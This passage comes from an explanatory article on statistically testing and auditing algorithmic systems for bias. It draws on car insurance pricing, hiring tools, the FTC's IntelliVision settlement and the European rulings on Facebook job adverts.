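|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 3,961 and 2,544 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −0.5 (−1.7 to 0.7) |
| Aged 22–50 and 51 or over | 2,241 and 4,545 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −0.5 (−1.7 to 0.7) |
| Lower and higher income, judged by type of insurance | 358 and 1,571 | 5.9% and 5.7% | 0.1 (−2.6 to 2.8) |
| Non-white and white | 164 and 757 | 6.7% and 7.3% | −0.6 (−4.8 to 3.7) |

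The system passed for sex, age and income, and still passed in the main analysis after the company adjusted for the guideline and other characteristics. The results for race in the table are also within the limit, but the adjusted intervals extended slightly beyond it, reaching −5.8 and 5.7 points at the extremes. Selvaraj and colleagues therefore called the evidence on race inconclusive.

They were right to be cautious. The records gave no race in 86.9% of cases, and the patients with a recorded race may not be typical. The 6.7% error rate for non-white patients also rests on about 11 errors. With one fewer error, the interval in the table would have crossed the limit. The verdict also depends on the choice of interval. With 90% intervals, all three adjusted results for race would probably have fitted within the limit. A less scrupulous company could have switched to 90% intervals after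 seeing the data and announced a pass.

The 5-point limit is generous for a system with an error rate of about 6%, because it would have allowed a rate of 6% for one group and 11% for another, nearly twice as high. The differences by sex and age are much smaller and would have met a 2-point limit.

A more serious weakness is that the measure adds together two errors with different effects. An unnecessary review delays a patient's treatment, while a wrongful approval mostly costs the insurer. If the software delayed more women and wrongly approved more men, the two disparities could cancel out in the total. Selvaraj and colleagues acknowledge that the nurses' decisions may themselves be biased, and that broad categories such as "non-white" can hide differences within them. Their findings cover only cases that a nurse reviewed.

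### Car insurance in Illinois

Fei Huang and Giles Hooker applied an equivalence test to other companies' products in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*. They used quotes that ProPublica had collected from 34 car insurers across 923 Illinois zip codes. Every quote was for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. The average price was $482 a year in the 104 zip codes where at least half of residents were not white, 35.5% more than the $356 average elsewhere. The state's figures for insurance claims were only 11.6% higher in those 104 zip codes.

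Huang and Hooker adjusted for those claims figures and for whether the zip code was in Chicago. To pass, an insurer had to keep the remaining gap within $18.51, or 5% of the average price, and the ratio of prices between 0.8 and 1.25. All 34 insurers failed, with gaps ranging from $34 to $158 a year.

The results depended mostly on the 5% limit. Under the ratio limit alone, which resembles the four-fifths rule, 17 insurers would have passed, 9 would have failed and 8 would have needed more data. The two limits give different results because a ratio of 1.25 allows one area to pay a quarter more than another.

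The study also looked for proxy discrimination, in which a pricing factor stands in for race. It compared a factor's weight in two statistical models, one without race and one with it, as in the last step of Colorado's draft rule for life insurers. If adding race changes the weight, the factor had been absorbing some of the effect of race.

An auditor then has to decide whether the change is larger than chance would produce. The usual formula adds the variances of the two weights as though they came from separate samples. But both models use the same prices, so their errors rise and fall together and largely cancel when one weight is subtracted from the other. In the same way, someone can find the weight of a coat quite accurately by standing on a faulty bathroom scale with it and without it. The correct formula subtracts twice the covariance, which measures how closely the two errors move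 together:

variance of the change = variance of weight 1 + variance of weight 2 − 2 × covariance

This correction reduced the standard error by 92% on average. At one insurer, Farmers Automobile, the weight changed by 22%, which was 1.1 standard errors by the usual formula (not significant) and 12.6 by the corrected one. The usual formula flagged none of the 34 insurers. With the corrected formula, the change was significant at all 34, and at 16 it also exceeded 10%, the minimum Huang and Hooker had chosen for a change that matters.

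The price test also needed a correction, because the standard formula treats the differences between a program's prices and those predicted by the auditor's simple model as random noise. A pricing program always gives the same quote for the same details, so these differences are not random. The corrected standard errors ranged from 31% smaller to 78% larger than the uncorrected ones. All the insurers would have failed either way, but the correction could change the result in a closer case.

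These results demonstrate the method well but are much weaker evidence against any particular insurer. The data cover only one type of driver and describe neighbourhoods rather than individual customers. The claims figures date from 2012 to 2014 and the quotes from 2017. Insurers may have had legitimate reasons for their prices that the public data do not include, and the industry disputed ProPublica's original analysis on similar grounds. The proxy test is further limited because the only factor available to test was the state's claims figure, which the price test had treated as a legitimate measure of risk and which the insurers may not have used in their pricing.

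### Small and overlapping groups

Some groups are so small that even the worst treatment of them would not be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates these "resolution limits". If a system refuses 90% of all applicants, an auditor who presumes fairness cannot find a disparity against a group with fewer than 35 members, even if the system refuses all of them. Thirty-five refusals in a row would happen by chance about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵), which is the most that a two-sided test at the 5% level allows at each end.

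Ferrara and colleagues propose a Bayesian test for groups like these. It starts by treating all possible rates as equally plausible, updates those probabilities with the data, and reports the range that contains the gap with 95% probability. This is more reliable than the standard formula when some counts are below about 30. However, the test still treats the system as fair unless the data show otherwise, so it usually doesn't protect a small group. To certify a system, a tester should compare the same range with the limit, as in an equivalence test.

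No formula can make up for having too few people from a group in the test. If a system makes no errors on 20 members of a group, its true error rate for that group could still be as high as 14%. The tester should recruit more people from small groups, or combine data from several years or from several employers that use the same version of the tool. If that is impossible, the tester should report "not enough information" for that group, even when the system looks good overall.

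Because groups overlap, a bias against older women can appear twice, in the results for women and in those for people over 50, or be hidden in both. Testing each combination of sex and age separately avoids both problems but makes the groups smaller, so the tester should test only the combinations that the harm analysis identified.

### Many comparisons

If an auditor presumes fairness and runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on a system that is in fact fair, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of tests, so that the auditor flags a group only if its p-value is 0.0025 or less. (The p-value is the probability of measuring a gap at least this large if there were no true gap.) This correction also limits false alarms when groups overlap, but it misses many real disparities.

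The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Tang and colleagues use, is less strict. It limits the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 × 1/20, the next with 0.05 × 2/20, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value that is no larger than its threshold, and flag that group and all those before it.

Suppose the four smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. An auditor would flag four groups without correction, three with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, and one with the stricter method. The guarantee that Tang and colleagues prove for their version assumes that the groups do not overlap.

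The problem is reversed when the seller has the burden of proof. If a system must pass all 20 comparisons, an unacceptable one is no more likely to pass than with a single test, so the significance level needs no correction. But a fair system may fail. With 80% power in each of 20 independent tests, it has only a 1% chance of passing them all. To raise this to 80% for a system with a 10% error rate and a 5-point limit, the seller would need about 1,260 people per group, roughly double the number for one comparison.

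Providers can also misuse the test by repeating it until a system passes. A system exactly at its limit has about a 5% chance of passing any one test, so a provider that repeats the test on 20 new samples has a 64% chance of at least one pass. The results should therefore count every attempt, including the failures. Cen and Alur add that reusing the same data for later audits invalidates the usual guarantees, so a provider that changes a system after it fails should test the new version on new people.

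### Group membership guessed from names and addresses

Testers who have no record of people's ethnicity often guess it from names and addresses. The actuaries warned about Colorado's draft that wrong guesses mix the groups together and usually make a gap between them look smaller. Wrong guesses can also make the gap look larger. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that the errors depend on a neighbourhood's racial make-up and income, and remain linked to insurance prices after the usual adjustments.

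Suppose an insurer charges $1,200 to everyone in one neighbourhood and $1,000 to everyone in the rest of the city. Of its 1,000 Black customers, 500 live in the expensive neighbourhood, so Black customers pay $1,100 on average. Of its 1,000 white customers, 100 live there, so white customers pay $1,020 on average. The true gap is $80. If the tester infers race from addresses, labelling everyone in the expensive neighbourhood as Black and everyone else as white, the measured gap is $200.

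Asking people is the best remedy, provided that they can decline and the decision-makers do not see their answers. A tester who cannot ask everyone can ask a random sample, check how often the guesses are wrong in each type of neighbourhood, and correct the estimate. If the verdict depends on the method of guessing, the tester does not have enough information to certify the system.

### Test data unlike real use

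A test result applies to the mix of people tested. Suppose the screening tool has a 2-point gap between men and women who are native speakers of the local language, and a 10-point gap between men and women who are not. If native speakers are 90% of each sex in the test, the overall gap is 2.8 points and the tool could pass. If they are only half of each sex among the bus company's applicants, the gap in use is 6 points.

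Singh and colleagues recommend first defining the target population, here everyone who applies for the driving jobs, and then sampling at random within each group. If some people refuse to take part, the tester should check whether they differ from those who agree. A tester who knows the true mix of applicants can also reweight the results, as long as the test includes enough people of each kind. If this is not possible, the claim should name the narrower population, such as "native speakers applying for driving jobs".

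The system tested may also differ from the one in use. Cen and Alur note that an auditor needs some assurance that a system behaves the same way once it is deployed. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* recommends submitting all the test cases within a short period, in case the company updates its model halfway through, and recording the version each time. It also recommends storing the data with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change. An auditor could also submit some cases through the website or app that customers use, so that the company cannot tell them from ordinary ones.

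### Limits chosen after seeing the results

A tester who already knows the gap can choose a limit that gives the result they want. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* estimates from the COMPAS data, with 90% confidence, that precision was at least 2.5 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. This is a violation if the limit is 1 point but not if it is 3 points, so a critic of COMPAS could have chosen the first limit and a defender the second.

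The result also depends on treating precision for white defendants as exactly known, although it is calculated from only about 850 people with high scores. Allowing for that uncertainty reduces the 2.5 points to about 1.3. At 95% confidence it falls to about 0.6, which no longer violates even the 1-point limit.

The draft European standard prEN 18283 requires providers to set their tolerances before testing. A provider should fix the rest of its plan at the same time, including the groups, the measure, the adjustments, the width of the interval, the number of people and the treatment of missing data. The provider can leave a dated copy of the plan with someone outside the company. A provider that doesn't yet know enough to write such a plan can explore one half of its data freely, write the plan, and then run the test once on the other half.

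## Reporting the result, outside checks and retesting

Suppose the screening tool has passed its test on the gap between women and men, and the provider now has to tell buyers. The test supports the claim that this gap is within the set limit for the kind of applicants tested. It doesn't support "bias-free hiring", which the provider's sales staff would like to advertise. In the United States, claiming more than the evidence supports can also break the law.

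### The IntelliVision case

IntelliVision, a Californian company, makes face recognition software for home security systems. Between 2018 and 2024 it advertised "zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces", according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025). In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against deceptive advertising, brought a complaint alleging that IntelliVision had no adequate evidence for the claim. The FTC also alleged that the training images showed only about 100,000 people, and that the company had used software to create variants of those images, which adds more images but no new people.

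Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, voted for the complaint without accepting that an unbiased system must have equal error rates. His *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) notes that "bias" could also refer to the developers' intentions or to carelessness in training, but that a company using the word without defining it must have evidence that its claim is true under every meaning a reasonable customer might give the word. One such meaning is unequal error rates, and IntelliVision's differed substantially by sex and race.

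This gives sellers a strong reason to state which norm they claim to meet. A seller who promises equal true positive rates needs evidence about those rates, but one who promises "zero bias" in a hiring tool may need to show equal selection rates, error rates and precision together. That is impossible for a useful but imperfect tool when base rates differ between groups.

In January 2025 the FTC voted 5–0 to finalise a settlement that bars IntelliVision for 20 years from claiming that its face recognition is unbiased, unless it has competent and reliable tests to support the claim. Qualified people must carry out the tests objectively, using methods that experts accept. The company must record the date, method and results, and the source and number of both the images and the people in them. Each violation could cost it up to $51,744. The FTC's *Selling facial recognition technology or other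 biometric information technologies* (2024) adds that sellers must already have this proof when they make the claim.

The agency has since become more reluctant to restrict AI companies. In December 2025 it cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026) describes this as the first result of a White House instruction to review orders that burden AI innovation. The FTC explained that it should not condemn a technology merely because people could misuse it. That reasoning does not protect false advertising, however. Digital Policy Alert's *FTC investigation into IntelliVision regarding alleged bias* lists the IntelliVision order as still in force.

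A newer proposal could affect companies that deliberately reduce bias. In July 2026 the FTC published a draft of its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, explains the draft's theory that companies selling AI as a source of knowledge imply that they have not slanted its answers. Under this theory, a company that has slanted the answers could avoid deceiving customers by clearly disclosing it.

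The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) argues in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that the draft wrongly treats any attempt to correct bias as a loss of accuracy. This is a good point, since correcting an oximeter that misreads dark skin makes it both less biased and more accurate. But some corrections do reduce accuracy, and a seller should disclose the reduction whatever happens to the draft.

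### A claim that others can check

The screening tool's provider could replace "bias-free hiring" with the statement below. The figures are hypothetical.

| Part of the claim | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Screening tool, version 3.2, set to shortlist 50 applications per job |
| Use | Choosing which applications a recruiter reads for full-time bus driving jobs |
| Measure | Share of qualified applicants whom the tool rejects; "qualified" means passing a road test by outside examiners |
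| Limits | A gap of 4 percentage points between groups, and a rate of 24% for either sex; fixed in May 2026, before testing |
| People tested | 10,000 qualified women and 10,000 qualified men, from a random sample of applicants to 60 bus companies, June to September 2026 |
| Number of attempts | One |
| Known cost | 0.6 percentage points less accurate than another version, which had a larger gap between women and men |
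| Not tested | Religion, except through names; sexual orientation; disability; any other job |
| Tested by | The provider; no outside check yet |
| Valid until | September 2027, or any earlier change to the tool, its settings, the applicants or the job |

| Groups compared | Wrongly rejected | Gap, with 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 22% and 20% | 2 points (1.1 to 2.9) | Pass |
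| 600 women aged 50 or over and 8,000 men under 50 | 24% and 20% | 4 points (1.0 to 7.0) | Not enough information |
| 1,500 non-native and 18,500 native speakers of the local language | 30% and 20.3% | 9.7 points (7.7 to 11.7) | Fail |

Most sales departments would want to leave out the last row. The remaining statements would still be true without it, but buyers would assume that the tool had met its whole specification. The provider should therefore publish a verdict for every comparison it planned, including the ones it couldn't complete. It should also fix the tool before selling it for this use, or have recruiters read non-native speakers' applications themselves.

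An advert can link to the two tables and include a short result such as "Within our 4-point limit for women and men; failed for non-native speakers." IntelliVision's phrase about millions of faces would not belong there even if it were true, because the amount of training data does not show how many mistakes a program makes.

### Who can check the claim

Buyers also need a reason to believe the figures. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) compare what different parties can see in hiring systems. Makers often don't know how employers use the algorithms they design. Auditors have limited access to private models and training data. Regulators mostly read documents and depend on complaints and on audits from the companies they oversee.

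Their incentives differ too.

| Who checks | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The maker | Can test the model before anyone uses it | Loses sales by reporting a failure |
| An auditor whom the maker pays | Can compare the test with those of other clients | Wants repeat business, and may see only what the client supplies |
| A regulator | Doesn't depend on the maker for income | May not learn that there is anything to investigate |
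| Outsiders, such as campaigners | Don't need the maker's permission | Usually see only what goes into the system and what comes out |

A paid auditor is more credible if someone other than the client chooses the auditor, or if the contract guarantees that the results will be published whatever they are. Outsiders have the least access, but they have found disparities that a maker had failed to correct.

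### Facebook's job adverts

Anyone can buy an advert on Facebook, so the campaign group Global Witness could test how the site distributes job adverts without seeing its algorithm. In 2022 and 2023, the group posted adverts for real jobs in several countries, without targeting either sex. It got the audience figures from Ad Manager, Facebook's tool for advertisers, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*.

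The lopsided French audiences for preschool teaching and mechanics' jobs were part of a wider pattern. Across the countries tested, men made up 90.9% of the audience for stereotypically male jobs, and women made up 78.6% of the audience for stereotypically female ones, as MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports.

Comparing different jobs made this a better test than using a single advert. The audience was mostly men for some jobs and mostly women for others, whereas if Facebook just had more male users, men would have been overrepresented for every job. The test could not show why the audiences differed, but one likely reason is that the algorithm learns from what users click.

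Global Witness and two women's rights organisations complained to the human rights and data protection authorities in France and the Netherlands. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled against Meta's Irish subsidiary, which manages Facebook's adverts in Europe. The complainants' lawyers set out its reasoning in Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*:

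1. Showing people job adverts is a service, so the law on equal treatment applies to it.
2. Global Witness's results were enough to create a presumption of indirect discrimination.
3. Meta therefore had to refute the presumption, and did not.
4. Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to counteract any that it finds.

The second and third steps matter most for outside testers. Global Witness could count who saw the adverts but could not examine the algorithm. Meta could, so it was fair to expect an explanation from Meta.

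Meta told CNN in 2023 that it does not let advertisers target job adverts by gender, according to Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. This did not answer the complaint, because Global Witness had not targeted anyone by gender. The disparity arose when Facebook chose whom to show the adverts to, and Meta acknowledged that gender could be part of that algorithm.

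Its other defence, that the system shows people what interests them, is stronger. An advertiser looking for likely applicants may not want to pay to reach people who never click. But an algorithm that learns from clicks is unlikely to detect a woman's interest in becoming a mechanic if it hardly ever shows her the job.

France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, also found indirect discrimination on 10 October 2025. It recommended changes and gave Meta three months to report the steps it had taken. Meta rejected the decision in November, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*. The Dutch ruling is not legally binding either, although experts told CNN that a court would have to consider it if the case went further.

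The outsiders showed a disparity but could not make Meta remove it, and about two years passed between their tests and the first decision. They also relied on figures that Facebook chose to give advertisers. A rejected job applicant usually gets no such figures and may not know that a program read the application.

### Should makers assess themselves?

Most providers of high-risk systems in the EU will assess their own compliance, without having to publish their bias profiles. Napolitano adds that a provider can even declare that its system is not high-risk. Discovering discrimination then depends on somebody deciding to look for it, and Napolitano points out that people cannot challenge what is hidden from them. The EU's Court of Justice became involved in the case of SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, only because a person who had been refused credit challenged the decision.

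The arguments for self-assessment are cost, speed and confidentiality. A small company might have to pay more for an outside audit than it earns from a product. A provider that improves its tool every month can't wait three months for each approval, and the delay could keep a less biased version from applicants. Outside auditors may also need to see trade secrets and applicants' personal records, which increases the risk of a leak.

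Cost and speed are good reasons to let makers run most tests, but they don't justify hiding the results. Confidentiality doesn't either, because the provider's two tables reveal neither its code nor anyone's application. The European draft also makes self-assessment somewhat more demanding by requiring providers to show that a system is acceptable, instead of presuming it is.

A regulator could let makers test their own products and recheck a random sample of their reports. Suppose a false report would earn a maker €50,000, and the regulator rechecks one report in ten and always detects a false one. A fine above €500,000 would make false reports unprofitable on average, although nine reports in ten would need no outside check. The sample has to be random, since a maker who knew which products the regulator would recheck could report honestly on only those.

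People also dispute who should write the standards. *Standardised bias?* accepts that standards bodies can respond to new technology faster than legislators, and that their standards give companies legal certainty. But it questions whether bodies with mainly technical expertise have the legitimacy to decide what counts as fair. In a draft decision of January 2025, the European Commission told the standards bodies to gather expertise in fundamental rights.

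In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked for more openness in standard-setting. That would help outsiders influence the rules before they are final, but providers would still need to publish their results so that a rejected applicant could see which limit a provider had chosen.

### When every component passes

Many hiring systems combine products from several companies. A parser extracts information from CVs, a ranking program scores it, and the employer sets the cut-off. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that each part can look unbiased on its own even when the combination discriminates.

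Suppose 500 qualified women and 500 qualified men apply, and 100 of the women and 20 of the men have had a career break. The parser reads printed dates equally well for both sexes and leaves the months of a career break blank. For both sexes, the ranking program wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants with complete records and 50% of those with a blank.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Complete records | 400 | 480 |
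| Wrongly rejected, at 10% | 40 | 48 |
| Records with a blank | 100 | 20 |
| Wrongly rejected, at 50% | 50 | 10 |
| Total wrongly rejected | 90 of 500 (18%) | 58 of 500 (11.6%) |

The parser's maker tested how accurately the parser reads dates and found no gap. The ranking program's maker tested the program on complete records and also found no gap. Used together, the two products have a gap of 6.4 points, which is above the 4-point limit.

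The parser's maker could fix this by labelling career breaks, or the ranking program's maker could stop penalising blanks, so each can reasonably blame the other. The employer may be legally responsible but can't change either product. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend contracts that specify who corrects a bias, how quickly and at whose expense. They also want employers and vendors to log the version, settings and manual changes behind each decision, and they want employers to reconsider past applicants after discovering a bias.

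Their study reviews research and law, so it explains how such failures can happen but doesn't measure how often they do. It also goes too far in claiming that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system, even if everyone cooperated. The employer can find a disparity by submitting applications to the whole system and counting the decisions, although finding the cause requires help from the makers. The employer should therefore require a test of the combined system and treat certificates for separate parts as preliminary evidence.

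### When to test again

New York's hiring law requires an audit every year, but a system can change the day after its audit. Any of the following should prompt a new test.

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold |
|---|---|
| A new version of any component | It may reject different people or pass on different information |
| A new cut-off or shortlist length | Disparities can be larger among the highest scorers |
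| Different applicants | The system may make more mistakes about the new applicants |
| New job requirements | The old scores may undervalue people with newer qualifications |
| A new use, such as promotion | "Qualified" now means something else |
| An attempt to remove a bias | The attempt may fail |

A rise in applications can increase a disparity even if the program hasn't changed. Suppose men's and women's scores follow bell curves of the same width, but women's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. A cut-off that selects 5% of men selects about 3.25% of women, a ratio of 0.65. If applications increase tenfold but the number of interviews doesn't, the employer might raise the cut-off until it selects only 0.5% of men. It would then select about 0.28% of women, a ratio of 0.55.

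Facebook's earlier experience in the United States shows why a fix needs its own test. In a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, the company agreed to stop its algorithm from using gender and age to choose audiences for job adverts. The new system later showed one company's advert for drivers to more than 20,000 people, 87% of them men, according to ProPublica's *Facebook Ads Can Still Discriminate Against Women and Older Workers*. One advert is weak evidence about the whole system, especially without a comparison between jobs like the one Global Witness made, but it shows that removing gender from the inputs did not guarantee a balanced audience.

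Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend audits at least every quarter. A full test that often would be unrealistic for the screening tool because it takes thousands of road tests. After a small update, the provider could instead run the 20,000 stored applications through the new version and count the decisions that change. If 30 change, the gap between women and men can have moved by at most 30 ÷ 10,000, or 0.3 points. The upper end of the interval would rise from 2.9 to about 3.2, still within the limit. This shortcut works only if the applicants and the job have not changed and the developers have not used the stored applications to tune the new version.

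### A fair test of an unjust system

Ragnedda and Ruiu object that an audit may begin too late, after an institution has already decided what the system is for. A welfare agency might use a program to choose which claimants to investigate, and stop their payments for months during each investigation. The program could wrongly flag 5% of honest claimants in every ethnic group and pass its audit, while leaving thousands of honest people without money for food. Ragnedda and Ruiu use the term "bias laundering" for the danger that an institution turns a political choice into a technical target, then presents it to the public with an audit's authority.

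They propose that every important audit should answer four questions:

- Who defined the problem, and what alternatives did they consider?
- Who controls the data, the model and the contract?
- Who benefits, and who bears the cost of errors?
- Who can challenge a decision and get it corrected?

The third question would expose the welfare agency's problem, because the agency saves money while honest claimants go without. But the questions have no pass mark, and an auditor has no special authority to decide how a country should treat people on benefits. For a public system, that decision belongs to elected politicians, and they should make it before anyone tests the program. An auditor can still record who made the decision, what they rejected and what happens to people the program wrongly flags. If nobody had the power to reject the system, the auditor should report that beside the error rates.
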